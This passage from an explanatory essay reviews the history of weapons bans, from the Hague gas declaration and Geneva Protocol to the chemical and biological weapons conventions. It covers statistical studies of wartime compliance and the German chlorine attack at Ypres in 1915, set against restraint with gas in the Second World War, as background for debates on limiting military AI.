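# When states break weapons bans under pressure: what predicts it, and what it implies for limits on military AI

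## Which weapons have been banned, and what counts as breaking a ban?

A weapons ban is an agreement in which states promise one another not to use, make or keep a particular kind of weapon. Since the nineteenth century, governments have negotiated bans covering poison gas, germ weapons, submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of towns, landmines, blinding lasers and certain missiles. Many have held, but others failed, often when a government was losing a war, feared a rival or faced a revolt at home. This record is getting new attention because governments and campaigners are now discussing limits on military uses of artificial intelligence (AI). In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre review the older bans to work out which limits on AI might last.

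### The main agreements

The first modern rule on gas came from a peace conference at The Hague in 1899. The *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, covers only projectiles whose "sole object" is to spread gas. A second Hague conference revised the general rules of land war in 1907. Article 25 of those rules prohibits bombarding undefended towns "by whatever means", though the scholar Adam Roberts points out that the word "undefended" is unclear.

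*The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) describes how diplomats tried and failed to restrict the trade in poison gases after the First World War. The United States proposed the restriction, but states without a chemical industry objected that it would leave them with no answer to a neighbour that made its own gas. Many of the chemicals also had commercial uses, and the delegates had no good way to tell a peaceful shipment from a military one. They settled for a ban on use, and a Polish general, Kazimierz Sosnkowski, persuaded them to ban germ warfare too.

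Five naval powers signed a treaty on gas and submarines at Washington in 1922, but it never took effect because France disliked the submarine clauses and refused to ratify it. The powers wrote new submarine rules into a naval treaty in 1930. In 1936 they copied those rules word for word into a document that any state could accept, with no time limit, according to the Red Cross introduction in lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* (1936).

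| Agreement | What it forbids | Who joined | How members check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 Hague gas declaration | Firing projectiles whose sole object is to spread poison gas | Germany, France and Russia in 1900, Britain in 1907; never the United States | No checks |
| 1907 Hague rules on bombardment | Attacking undefended towns, villages and buildings | 41 governments took part; in force from 1910 | No checks, but a violator may owe compensation |
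| 1925 Geneva Protocol | Using poison gas or germ weapons in war | 146 states by April 2025 | No checks in the text; the UN can investigate alleged use |
| 1936 submarine rules | Sinking a merchant ship before its passengers and crew are safe, unless it refuses to stop or resists search | All the great powers by 1937 | No checks |
| 1972 Biological Weapons Convention | Developing, making, acquiring or keeping germ and toxin weapons | 189 states | Yearly reports by members; no inspections |
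| 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention | Making, acquiring, keeping or using chemical weapons | 193 states | Declarations and international inspections |

The dates for the 1899 declaration come from the Dutch government's treaty database, where it is listed as *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the use of projectiles*. The UK government's *Procès-Verbal relating to the Rules of Submarine Warfare* records that Germany accepted the rules on 23 November 1936 and the Soviet Union in February 1937. A newspaper report from the time, held in New Zealand's Papers Past archive, noted that the Soviet Union was the last great power to accept.

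Few states remain outside the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention. OPCW (2025), the annual report of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, lists Israel, which signed the chemical convention but never ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan, which neither signed nor ratified it. The *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), from the UN disarmament office (UNODA), lists four states that signed without ratifying (Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria) and four that never signed (Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel). SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* gives the biological convention 190 members, while the UN office gives 189.

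The two conventions differ most in how compliance is checked. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW inspects declared stocks and factories. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and negotiations on a binding protocol to strengthen it stopped in 2001. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes a working group that has taken up verification again since 2022. The group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026.

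### Use bans and possession bans

The first four agreements in the table are use bans, under which a state may not use the weapon in war but may develop, make and stockpile it. The two later conventions are possession bans, under which a state may not develop, make or keep the weapon.

Whether a treaty bans use or possession affects how a breach happens and who notices. A state with gas shells in store can break a use ban within hours of deciding to, and the enemy's soldiers will know. A state that has actually given up its stocks needs time to rebuild them, but one that secretly keeps or rebuilds them may go unnoticed for years. The Biological Weapons Convention is especially vulnerable to hidden breaches because it defines the weapon by purpose. Members may not hold germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or peaceful ends, so a culture that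 is lawful in a vaccine plant is unlawful in a weapons plant. Sosnkowski warned the delegates in 1925 that a state could manufacture germ weapons "with absolute secrecy".

### How reservations changed the Geneva Protocol

A reservation is a condition that a state attaches to a treaty when it joins. France attached two when it ratified the Protocol in May 1926, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). It would be bound only towards other members, and it would no longer be bound towards any enemy whose armed forces or allies broke the ban. Britain and the Soviet Union made the same reservations. The United States, which joined only in 1975, made a narrower one, according to the list of members reproduced by ProCon. It kept the right to retaliate in kind with chemical weapons but not with germ weapons.

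Zanders argues that the reservations mostly spelled out what the Protocol's own wording implied. Its members agreed to be bound "as between themselves", which he reads as a contract that lapses towards a party that breaks it. On this reading, a member could lawfully use gas against a state that had used it first, a state that had never joined, or a colony or insurgent group, neither of which could be a party. The clause about allies weakened the ban further, because if one member of a coalition used gas, the enemy was released from its obligations towards all the others. NTI's *Geneva Protocol* concludes that the reservations and the contract form together made the Protocol a no-first-use agreement.

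The later conventions removed the right to retaliate in kind that many states had reserved under the Geneva Protocol. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention undertake "never in any circumstances" to hold the weapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has similar language. Most states have since withdrawn their reservations to the Protocol, but NTI lists 23 that have not, among them China, India, Syria and the United States. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed *Measures to uphold the authority of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2024), which called on these states to withdraw their reservations, by 181 votes to none, with two abstentions. Israel and the United States had abstained at the committee stage, according to the United Nations press summary. For most of the 23, the reservation is now largely symbolic, since the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids them to retaliate with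 gas anyway. Only Israel and North Korea are not parties to that convention.

### What counts as defection

Defection is a state's failure to keep a weapons ban it has accepted, and it takes four forms. In open use, a government uses the weapon and makes little effort to hide it. Germany did this in the Second World War when its submarines sank merchant ships without warning, less than three years after it had accepted the 1936 rules. In a secret programme, a government keeps or builds a weapon it is banned from possessing, as the Soviet Union did with germ weapons. In loophole use, a government does what the ban was meant to prevent in a way the wording does not cover, as Germany did in 1915 when it released chlorine from cylinders instead of shells. In deniable use, a government uses the weapon and denies responsibility.

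A government can break a ban in several ways at once. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2018), Syria then used chemical weapons and failed to declare all its production sites and materials. Its government denied using the weapons.

The loophole category needs the most judgement because a loophole can be hard to tell from an honest dispute about what a ban means. The United States holds that the Geneva Protocol does not cover riot-control agents or herbicides, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) notes. A government that announces such a reading before it has any particular war in mind has a better claim to good faith than one that first adopts it during a war.

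Withdrawal resembles defection but belongs in a separate category. A state withdraws when it leaves a treaty by the treaty's own exit procedure, as several European states have recently done with the landmine convention and the United States did with a missile treaty in 2019. Withdrawal is lawful, but only once the notice period has ended. The 1899 declaration required a year's notice, and the National Security Archive's *Convention Respecting the Laws and Customs of War on Land* (1907) sets the same period. A state that gave notice and used the weapon a month later would still be defecting.

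The other is use by a state that never joined. Japan used gas in China from 1937 but had not ratified the Geneva Protocol, so it did not break that treaty. Most governments and scholars now regard the Protocol's rule as customary law, which binds every state, including those that never joined. Even so, a non-member's conduct is not evidence of whether states keep their promises under pressure. Japan and China had, however, both ratified the 1899 declaration, whose wording may still have covered gas shells fired in that war. The declaration ceased to bind once a non-member joined either side, so it would have lapsed in December 1941, when the United States entered the war on China's side.

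### Three kinds of pressure

Battlefield pressure comes from stalemate, heavy losses or approaching defeat in an ongoing war. It bears most directly on bans on use, since the weapon may already be in stock and commanders want it immediately. Lamberth and Scharre describe Germany's turn to gas as a search for a weapon that would break the deadlock at the front.

Competitive pressure is the peacetime fear that a rival is gaining a decisive military lead. It strains possession bans most, because a government that suspects a hidden programme abroad has a reason to start its own. A Brazilian admiral voiced this fear at the 1925 Geneva conference, saying that if one powerful state stayed out, the producing countries that kept the rules would be in a dangerously unequal position.

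Regime survival pressure is a threat to a government's hold on power, usually from inside the country. In a civil war it merges with battlefield pressure, as it did for Syria's government. The two are still worth separating because a government that loses a foreign war can often make peace and stay in office, while one that loses to rebels at home rarely can.

### A hard case: the American gas stockpile

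The United States joined the Geneva Protocol in April 1975 while it held one of the world's two largest stocks of poison gas. It kept that stock through the rest of the Cold War, under strong competitive pressure from the Soviet Union, and resumed production in 1987. It did not use the gas in war, so whether it broke the ban depends on whether keeping and producing the gas count as violations.

Possessing the weapons, even in secret, did not breach the Geneva Protocol, which banned only their use. The American reservation, which kept the right to retaliate, would have made little sense if the United States could not own them.

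After the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, the same shells became illegal to keep except while awaiting destruction. Eight members, including Russia and the United States, declared stocks totalling about 72,300 tonnes. They had until 2007 to destroy them, with one possible five-year extension. The United States finished in July 2023, about eleven years after the latest date allowed. That was a failure to meet a treaty obligation, but it fits none of the four forms, because the government had declared the stock, inspectors could monitor its destruction, and nobody gained a usable weapon from the delay. The same test would treat any member, powerful or not, as late if it declared everything and destroyed it slowly. It would not clear Syria, which hid part of its programme and used gas.

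### The selection problem

Most members of most weapons bans have kept them, but it is hard to tell how much the treaties caused this, because states tend to join bans they already mean to keep. This difficulty also applies to the Biological Weapons Convention, which CBW Events cautiously credits with a major part in keeping germ weapons from spreading as widely as commentators had feared.

Comparing a treaty's members with non-members can be very misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are 100 states. Seventy have no interest in poison gas, and the other 30 want it enough that half of them will eventually use it, whether or not they join a ban. All 70 uninterested states join, since they give up nothing they want, and ten of the 30 join for the sake of their reputations. The ban then has 80 members, of which five use gas, or about 6 per cent. Of the 20 non-members, ten use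 it, or 50 per cent. The treaty seems to have cut gas use by seven-eighths, even though the example assumes it has no effect.

States also choose which weapons to ban. Lamberth and Scharre observe that governments resist limits on militarily valuable weapons, and that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. Existing bans may therefore have a good record partly because they cover weapons that states valued less.

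Membership lists only partly fit this pattern. Egypt, Israel and North Korea, all in tense regions, have stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention. But Haiti and Djibouti are outside the biological one, and nobody suspects them of wanting germ weapons. The UN office estimates that membership would cost Djibouti $21, so a shortage of officials to handle the paperwork is a likelier explanation than cost or ambition. Selection can also have the opposite effect, because a government that intends to cheat may join to lull its rivals, and its violations then make the treaty look weaker than it is.

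Scholars disagree about how much a treaty itself affects what states do. The political scientist James Morrow reviews the debate in a draft book chapter for IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009), a seminar series at New York University. Realists such as Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner hold that international law is "a product of state self-interest" and has no influence of its own. Others, such as Thomas Franck, answer that clear and consistently applied rules do create a sense of obligation, though not an absolute one. Morrow treats a law of war as a shared expectation about how each side will behave, which holds only while each side finds it worthwhile to comply given what the other is doing. On this account, a treaty works partly by separating willing states from unwilling ones, because opponents learn which limits a state accepts from whether it ratifies.

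The realist account and Morrow's make different predictions about restraint in war. If interests explain everything, whether both opponents have ratified the same treaty should make no difference once their interests are taken into account. If Morrow is right, restraint should be more common where both have ratified than where only one has. Luxembourg ratified the 1899 gas declaration and has never fired a gas shell, but this is almost no evidence about the declaration's effect. A state with full gas depots and a war going badly provides a much better test.

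## What do the statistics say predicts a breach in wartime?

James Morrow, a political scientist who sees the laws of war as shared expectations, tested that idea on twentieth-century wars between states. He and Hyeran Jo graded how each side behaved towards each of its enemies, and he then looked for what the worst cases had in common. In *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's resulting book, Chilton calls the book the most comprehensive empirical study of the subject, though he finds its explanation of the tests hard to follow.

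The study exists in several versions. *Compliance with the Laws of War* (Morrow and Jo 2006) describes the data, and *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow 2007) gives the main results. *Order within Anarchy* (Morrow 2014) expands them into a book covering nine issues, from the Boxer Rebellion to the Gulf War of 1991. The draft chapter for IILJ's 2009 seminar has the most detailed figures, which may differ a little from the book's. Belanger (2014) reused the 2007 data in *Fear, Hope, and War* and counted 222 directed pairs of enemies in 48 wars.

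### How Morrow and Jo graded the wars

A directed pair is one state's conduct towards one enemy, so Germany's treatment of French prisoners in the First World War and France's treatment of German prisoners are separate cases. Morrow and Jo left out pairs of enemies that never fought each other, such as the United States and Bulgaria in that war, and merged armies that served under one command. Morrow dropped one of the nine issues, the duty to declare war, from the main analysis because an enemy cannot respond to that breach in kind.

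For each case they searched histories and press reports, then scored how serious the breaches were and how often they happened. Morrow combined the two scores into four levels:

- Full compliance: the sources report no breach.
- High compliance: the breaches were minor, or major but rare.
- Low compliance: major breaches were common, but the state still observed the rule on many occasions.
- Noncompliance: the state committed major breaches on such a scale that the rule no longer mattered.

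According to the IILJ draft, compliance was full in 41 per cent of the 947 cases with usable evidence, high in 32 per cent and low in 21 per cent. The other 6 per cent were noncompliant.

Morrow then used ordinal probit, a statistical method for outcomes that can be ranked but have no fixed distance between the ranks. It assumes that each case has a hidden score for how badly the state behaved. Factors such as whether the state had ratified the treaty raise or lower the score, and three cut-off points divide it into the four levels. The method estimates the effects of all these factors together, so Morrow could compare a state that had ratified with one that had not, on the same issue and in an equally bloody war.

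Copying between enemies makes it hard to estimate how strongly each side responds to the other. If French conduct partly causes German conduct and German conduct partly causes French, a simple comparison exaggerates both effects. Morrow therefore replaced the enemy's actual conduct with a prediction of it based on other facts about the war. The main patterns held after that correction, and also when he gave more weight to well-documented cases.

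### The issue matters most

The subject of the rule made the largest difference to compliance. Compliance is about one level lower for the treatment of civilians, which has the worst record, than for chemical and biological weapons, which have the best. The table follows Morrow's ranking and uses the counts in the IILJ draft.

| Issue | Pairs of enemies | At least one side broke the rules | Both sides broke them |
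|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 102 | 23 | 9 |
| Armistices and ceasefires | 34 | 21 | 15 |
| Conduct at sea | 50 | 38 | 16 |
| Aerial bombing | 80 | 60 | 27 |
| Cultural property | 33 | 32 | 29 |
| Treatment of the wounded | 59 | 57 | 40 |
| Prisoners of war | 85 | 79 | 62 |
| Treatment of civilians | 90 | 88 | 79 |

Some of this gap comes from how Morrow and Jo handled missing evidence. They recorded no breach when specialist histories of gas and germ warfare did not mention a state. When nobody had documented how an army treated civilians, they assumed occasional killings, on the view that even the best armies commit some. They also counted every state as able to make gas, so a poor country that never owned a gas shell counts as fully compliant. The good record on gas therefore includes many states that had none to use. Still, the difference between 23 of 102 pairs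 and 88 of 90 is too wide for these assumptions to explain fully.

Morrow explains the ranking by how easily soldiers can break each rule without orders. Any rifleman can shoot a prisoner or rob a farmhouse, but only a ship's captain can abandon the crew of a sunken merchant ship, and nobody can fire gas until commanders have issued it. The enemy cannot easily tell whether a breach by an individual reflects government policy, and mistaken retaliation can set off a spiral of reprisals.

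Morrow (2009), in *Modeling Minutia*, models this as a game between soldiers who meet in pairs and either honour a rule or break it. Each scores 0 if both honour it and −1 if both break it. A soldier who breaks it alone scores a temptation T minus a personal reluctance, which is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the army, and his victim scores V, a negative number.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that T is 0.1, so that only one soldier in ten would break the rule against an enemy certain to honour it. If V is −1.2, about 13 per cent of soldiers break the rule in the best outcome where nobody wants to change his choice. If V is −1.5, the only such outcome is that everyone breaks it. Nine in ten would have preferred mutual restraint, but honouring the rule is too dangerous when even a few of the enemy might break it.

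The explanation fits the order of the table well, but other explanations could fit it too. The ban on gas may have a good compliance record because gas was seldom decisive, which is the selection problem again. Rules protecting civilians may have a bad record because civilians cannot shoot back, as Morrow acknowledges. The ranking still suggests that formal law matters less than the nature of the weapon or the target. States had a detailed convention on prisoners from 1929 and never brought any treaty on bombing into force, yet they complied better with the limits on bombing.

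Gas also fits one part of the theory badly. If the threat of retaliation enforces the ban, the two sides' conduct should match closely. But both sides used chemical or biological weapons in only nine of the 23 pairs where at least one did, and the average gap between the two sides' conduct was wider than on any other issue.

### Responses in kind and joint ratification

Reciprocity was the other large effect. In the IILJ draft's comparison of opponents, the two sides' conduct was at the same level in 580 of 1,066 cases and differed by more than one level in only 76. Morrow stresses that this reciprocity is looser than tit for tat, since a reply rarely equals the breach that provoked it.

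States replied more strongly to an enemy's violations when both sides had ratified the treaty. Morrow measured a reply by how much a state's average conduct worsened when its enemy's fell from high compliance to noncompliance. He reported that replies under joint ratification were 28 to 162 per cent stronger than in other pairs, though a footnote gives 26 per cent as the low end. The range is wide because it combines two comparisons. Replies were stronger than in pairs where neither side had ratified by 26 per cent for democracies and 43 per cent for other states. They were stronger than in pairs where only the replying state had ratified by 162 per cent for democracies and 117 per cent for other states.

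The worst arrangement seems to be one in which only one side has ratified. Those pairs had the weakest reciprocity and the poorest overall conduct. Pairs in which both sides had ratified looked much like pairs in which neither had in the simple tables, and the differences were not statistically significant.

In Chilton's account, the book's clearest illustration is the treatment of prisoners in the Second World War. About 4 per cent of Western prisoners died in German camps, compared with about 57 per cent of Soviet prisoners. Germany and the Western powers had ratified the relevant treaties, but the Soviet Union had not. Ratification can hardly explain the whole gap, because the German government had planned a war of extermination in the east.

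It is less certain whether joint ratification also prevents the first breach. Morrow groups gas, armistices, conduct at sea and bombing as issues with little noise. On these issues, both sides fully kept the rules in 57 per cent of pairs where both had ratified and 37 per cent of pairs where neither had. He concludes that ratification discourages breaches from starting but does not contain them once they have.

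But bombing distorts this comparison. No treaty on it ever took effect, so all 80 bombing pairs count as unratified, and most have a poor record. Subtracting them from the IILJ tables leaves 39 unratified pairs, of which 24 (62 per cent) kept the rules fully, slightly better than the pairs that had ratified. In the full model, which allows for differences between issues, joint ratification still deters breaches, but Morrow describes the effect as weak.

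He also expected clear rules to lead to firmer replies, because they help each side recognise a deliberate breach. The evidence for this is thin. Legal clarity strengthened replies only where at least one side had not ratified. Where both had ratified, the legal status of only ten breaches was in real dispute, too few to show much.

### Democracies, defeat and the timing of breaches

The next largest effect is among democracies, which Morrow found are more likely to comply with a treaty if they have ratified it, while ratification does not change the behaviour of other states. Democracies that had not ratified had the worst record, partly because they carried out most of the century's large bombing campaigns. Excluding bombing reduces their excess of breaches by about a third.

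Voters may punish leaders who break a public promise, or governments used to obeying courts at home may be inclined to obey international law too. Morrow's data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Chilton, in *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*, tested the role of voters with a survey experiment and found qualified support for the idea that democracies comply when they expect the other side to do the same.

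Non-democracies that had attached reservations to a treaty broke it somewhat more often than those that had not, but reservations made no significant difference among democracies. Morrow reads a reservation by a non-democracy as a warning that the state does not intend to comply fully.

Losing a war and fighting a bloodier one, the study's closest measures of battlefield pressure, each lowered compliance by a smaller amount. That is surprising if desperation is what leads states to break bans. However, the measure of losing is based on who lost in the end, so it counts Germany as a losing state in April 1915, when its armies stood deep inside France and Belgium. The data don't measure a government's fear of defeat when it decides to break a rule.

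Relative power hardly mattered. Stronger states behaved slightly worse than weaker ones when they were not bound by a treaty, but this difference disappeared when both sides had ratified one.

Breaches tended to come early in a war. The daily risk that a state would break a given rule for the first time fell by more than a third in the first ten days and by more than half within a month. The chance that a state had broken the rule rose to about 15 per cent after a month and passed 40 per cent after a year. Morrow's explanation is that a government that sees an advantage in a breach has no reason to wait. In 11 of 17 cases in which a state committed serious breaches unexpectedly early, he judged that the breaches favoured the violator even if the victim retaliated. In August 1914, for example, France seized German merchant ships while the British navy kept the German fleet in harbour.

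Morrow's IILJ draft gives little support to the common belief that losing states break rules as a last resort. It lists only nine cases in which a state began serious breaches after at least a year of war. The violator was behind in two and ahead in two, and neither side had the upper hand in the other five. Morrow's own prediction that late breaches would come from the winning side also failed, because no violator on the list was clearly winning. The one-year threshold excludes some breaches made under pressure. Germany's first large gas attack, for example, came after the front had frozen but less than nine months into the First World War.

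Morrow estimated that in an average case, the victim had a 95 per cent chance of committing its own breach within a month of the enemy's first. His simpler counts give a lower figure, even over the whole war. Of the 398 pairs where at least one side broke the rules on some issue, both sides did so in 277, or 70 per cent. A second breach soon after the first was not necessarily a reply, because both armies may have been planning the same thing.

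Retaliation mostly stayed within the issue where it began. Morrow found no regular pattern of states responding to the killing of prisoners, for example, by attacking civilians. But a state that behaved worse than expected in bombing, submarine warfare or chemical weapons, all of which are centrally controlled, tended to do so in the other two as well, probably because a government willing to order one kind of breach will order another.

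### Why another study found that treaties did not protect civilians

In *Covenants without the Sword* (2006), Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco studied interstate wars from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that states bound by the Hague or Geneva conventions deliberately killed fewer civilians than other states. The result was the same for democracies and for wars in which both sides were bound. Strategy did predict killing, with states killing more civilians in wars of attrition, in campaigns against guerrillas, in long wars and when they had expansive aims.

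Wallace's *Regulating Conflict* (2011) contrasts this with Morrow's finding that treaties shape the retaliation each side expects. The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Valentino and his colleagues examined only the treatment of civilians, where Morrow also found the worst conduct and where treaties should matter least under his theory, because soldiers meet civilians everywhere and the victims of a massacre can rarely retaliate. There was also no full convention on civilians until 1949, so in the first half of the century a state could be bound by the Hague rules and still have promised civilians rather little.

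They also used different measures. Valentino and his colleagues counted deaths, while Morrow graded conduct on a four-step scale, which can show an improvement from massive to occasional abuse but not how many people died. They still disagree about democracies. Morrow finds that ratification restrains them, while Valentino and his colleagues find that it did not restrain their treatment of civilians.

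*Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a later article on civilian targeting, could explain why some of these results conflict. It argues that states avoid targeting civilians when they expect a third country to punish them for it, so a treaty's effect may range from large to almost none depending on the war.

### Do states that keep the rules do worse?

Belanger used Morrow and Jo's data to test whether restraint makes states less likely to win, which would give governments under pressure a strong reason to abandon it. He found that states that complied better than their enemies tended to get better military and political outcomes. This held for eight of the nine issues, including chemical and biological weapons. The exception was armistices, where states that betrayed them seem to have gained. He argues that good treatment gives enemy soldiers a reason to surrender and enemy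 leaders a reason to settle.

It is hard to tell whether complying with the laws of war helps states win or whether winning makes it easier to comply. A winning army can more easily feed its prisoners, and Morrow found that losing states comply less. Belanger tried to address this by adding the law-of-war scores to several existing models of who wins wars, which account for other advantages a state may have. But his results are averages over 48 wars, and they give a general with a stalled offensive little reason to hold back a weapon he thinks might break the enemy's line.

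### From using weapons to acquiring them

A state can breach a possession ban without fighting anyone, but the statistics on such breaches are weaker. Poor Toulabi (2021) notes in *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* that the subject has had little attention. Between 1974 and 2014, the journal *International Security* published 127 articles with "nuclear" in the title, 5 with "chemical" and 6 with "biological".

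*Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?* (Horowitz and Narang, 2014) makes the best-known statistical claim, using data on which states had pursued or possessed nuclear, chemical or biological weapons since 1945. It found that states seeking nuclear weapons were also more likely to seek chemical and biological ones, and that states that got nuclear weapons tended to lose interest in the other two. On this account, chemical and biological weapons are a second-best deterrent, and the states most tempted to hold them are those that feel threatened and lack nuclear weapons.

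Poor Toulabi concluded that the substitute theory is a myth. He considers the Horowitz and Narang dataset a case of threat inflation. He compiled his own chronicle of chemical and biological programmes from 1946 to 2010 and reran the test on it. He then looked for combinations of conditions that lead states to start or end programmes, rather than a single driver.

The dispute is about how much evidence a researcher should require before recording that a secret programme existed. Western governments long suspected Libya of having a biological weapons programme, but British and American experts who inspected the country after 2003 found that there had never been one. Iraq had ended its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes about a decade before the United States invaded in 2003 to remove them. A researcher who relied on the intelligence estimates of the time would have recorded breaches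 in both countries that were not happening. Few states have ever had such programmes, so a handful of wrong entries can create or erase a statistical pattern.

### What the data leave out

Serious breaches of weapons bans are rare. Only 61 of Morrow's 947 cases were outright noncompliance. Many of the cases come from the two world wars, where a government that had decided to ignore a rule often did so against several enemies. If one such decision leads to breaches against ten enemies, those breaches are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

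Each grade also covers a whole war, so we cannot tell from the grades who escalated first or what prompted each step. French forces used chemical weapons in a small and scattered way at first, then on a large, centrally directed scale from the Battle of Verdun in 1916, and Morrow and Jo graded France on its conduct after Verdun. Some of the underlying list of wars is also unreliable. *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007* (Stam, Reiter and Horowitz, 2014) checked 95 wars in the Correlates of War project, from which Morrow took his cases, and found that more than 30 per cent needed at least one basic fact corrected, such as who took part or who won.

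Some cases graded as full compliance may include breaches that were never recorded, because armies conceal atrocities and obscure wars are poorly documented.

The data end in 1991, six years before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, so they cannot be used to test how a possession ban with inspectors performs in wartime. They also exclude civil wars such as Syria's. Chilton adds that interstate wars have become less common and that almost every state has now ratified the main treaties. Russia and Ukraine have both ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, as have nearly all other possible pairs of enemies, so joint ratification can no longer predict in which wars that ban will hold.

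## Why was gas used in 1915 but not between Germany and Britain in the Second World War?

Germany and Britain fought each other in both world wars, and both had accepted a ban on gas before each war began. Germany attacked with chlorine in April 1915, but in the second war neither country used gas against the other in more than five years of fighting. Comparing the two wars keeps the states and the weapon the same, which is an advantage over averages across many countries. However, by 1939 the ban had new wording, the armies expected to keep moving, and soldiers had gas masks.

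### From tear gas to chlorine

By the end of 1914 the armies in France and Belgium had dug in along a line from the Swiss border to the North Sea. Infantry who attacked across open ground lost heavily to machine guns and artillery and gained very little. Commanders looked for any way to break through, and chemicals were one of their leading options, according to Simon Jones Historian's *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War*. Germany, France and Britain had all researched them before the war, and the 1899 Hague declaration did not forbid such research.

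The first gases used in the war were irritants. In 1914 French soldiers took small tear-gas cartridges to the front, of a type French police already used. That October, German guns at Neuve-Chapelle fired shells that combined shrapnel with an irritant powder, which the French troops there seem to have barely noticed. Both governments could claim to have kept the declaration. Spreading gas was not the "sole object" of a shell that also scattered shrapnel, and tear gas did not asphyxiate anyone. The second defence was doubtful, however, because the declaration also covered "deleterious" gases, which is a broad term.

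Shells held too little gas to have much effect, and Germany was short of them. Erich von Falkenhayn, the chief of the general staff, had already set up a commission on chemical weapons, which the chemist Fritz Haber later joined. Haber proposed burying steel cylinders of chlorine in the front trenches and letting the wind carry the gas to the enemy lines. German chemical works made chlorine in bulk, so the army could get large amounts quickly. Haber became the weapon's institutional advocate, and by the end of the war about a thousand scientists in Germany were working on gas.

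The cylinders also gave Germany a legal argument, because gas released from a cylinder in a trench is not fired in a projectile. *Norms and Deterrence*, by Price and Tannenwald, recounts that Germany also argued that gas was no more cruel than blowing men apart with artillery. In the days before the attack, Germany issued communiqués accusing the British of using asphyxiating gas.

The argument about projectiles was weak even then, because Germany had also accepted the 1907 Hague rules of land war, which forbid poison and poisoned weapons however an army delivers them. Vec's *Juridification, Politicization, and Circumvention of Law* describes how the debate after the attack took up the much older ban on poison. Germany also offered its reading only once it needed it to justify a weapon, which counts against its good faith.

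On the afternoon of 22 April 1915, German troops north of Ypres, in Belgium, opened 5,730 cylinders along about six kilometres of front (seven, according to Zanders) and released some 150 tonnes of chlorine. The wind carried the gas to the French lines, where the French and Algerian soldiers had no masks. Those who could run fled, leaving a gap several kilometres wide. The German command had regarded the attack as a trial and kept few reserves nearby, so the Germans gained ground but did not take the town. Allied reports at the time gave a figure of 5,000 dead, but later estimates are nearer 1,000.

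The British commander, Sir John French, publicly condemned the attack at Ypres as barbarous. Soon afterwards, according to History News Network, he and other officers wanted gas of their own. In the meantime their men wore thick gauze pads, which one stretcher bearer found impossible to breathe through after a couple of minutes. Britain first attacked with chlorine at Loos on 25 September 1915, five months after Ypres, and in places the gas blew back over British troops. Mattox, in an essay on the moral arguments of the war, writes that both sides embraced gas despite their distaste for it.

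Both sides were soon also firing lethal gas in shells, which the declaration clearly banned. The declaration lapsed in April 1917, when the United States, which had not joined it, entered the war. Simon Jones Historian puts the war's gas casualties at about half a million, and other counts reach 1.3 million.

### Three limits and how long they lasted

Between the wars, governments and the public condemned three ways of fighting as especially inhumane: sinking merchant ships without warning, bombing civilians and using gas. Britain and Germany entered the Second World War intending to observe limits on all three. *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro, 1994) traces what happened to each limit.

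| Limit | Its status in September 1939 | Early incidents | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | Both states had accepted the 1936 rules | A U-boat sank the liner *Athenia* on the day Britain declared war | Germany largely ignored the rules against Britain by October 1939, and Britain followed in spring 1940 |
| Bombing of civilians | No treaty on air war, but an understanding between the two governments | British bombs on Mönchengladbach in May 1940, German bombs on London in August | Both sides were bombing cities by autumn 1940 |
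| Poison gas | Both states had ratified the Geneva Protocol and renewed their pledges | Mustard gas in Poland in 1939, at Bari in 1943 and at Anzio in 1944 | Neither state used gas against the other |

The legal status of the three limits does not explain this pattern. The submarine rules were as binding as the Geneva Protocol but failed first, and the understanding on bombing outlasted them without a treaty.

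Legro's explanation is organisational culture, the beliefs shared within an army, navy or air force about the right way to fight. Each service plans, trains and buys equipment for the kind of war it believes in. If a banned weapon suits those beliefs, officers are quick to blame the enemy for an incident, publicise it and urge escalation. If it does not, they play incidents down, accept the enemy's excuses and discourage propaganda. Ministers depend on officers for information and a choice of plans, so officers' preferences influence government decisions.

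The German submarine service was keen to use its U-boats, which its government had promised to restrain. Hitler ordered them to obey the rules because he hoped to avoid a long war with Britain and any war with the United States. But Karl Dönitz, their commander, had trained the crews to attack merchant shipping at every chance, and the navy explained the rules to them only on the eve of war. On 3 September 1939 the U-30, under Joseph Lemp, torpedoed the *Athenia* north-west of Ireland, and 112 people died by Legro's count. Lemp said he had mistaken her for an armed ship that was zigzagging without lights. Legro finds that neither was true, that the evening was clear and that the U-boat came close enough to see she had no guns. Hitler did not believe a U-boat was responsible, but Dönitz thought it quite possible.

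The British government treated the sinking as deliberate and took defensive measures, some of which also strained the rules. U-boat officers then cited those measures as a reason to drop the restrictions. A German naval staff paper that September suggested sinking darkened ships without warning, provided captains wrote in their logs that they had mistaken the ships for warships. At Nuremberg, Dönitz and a colleague testified that the navy never issued such an order.

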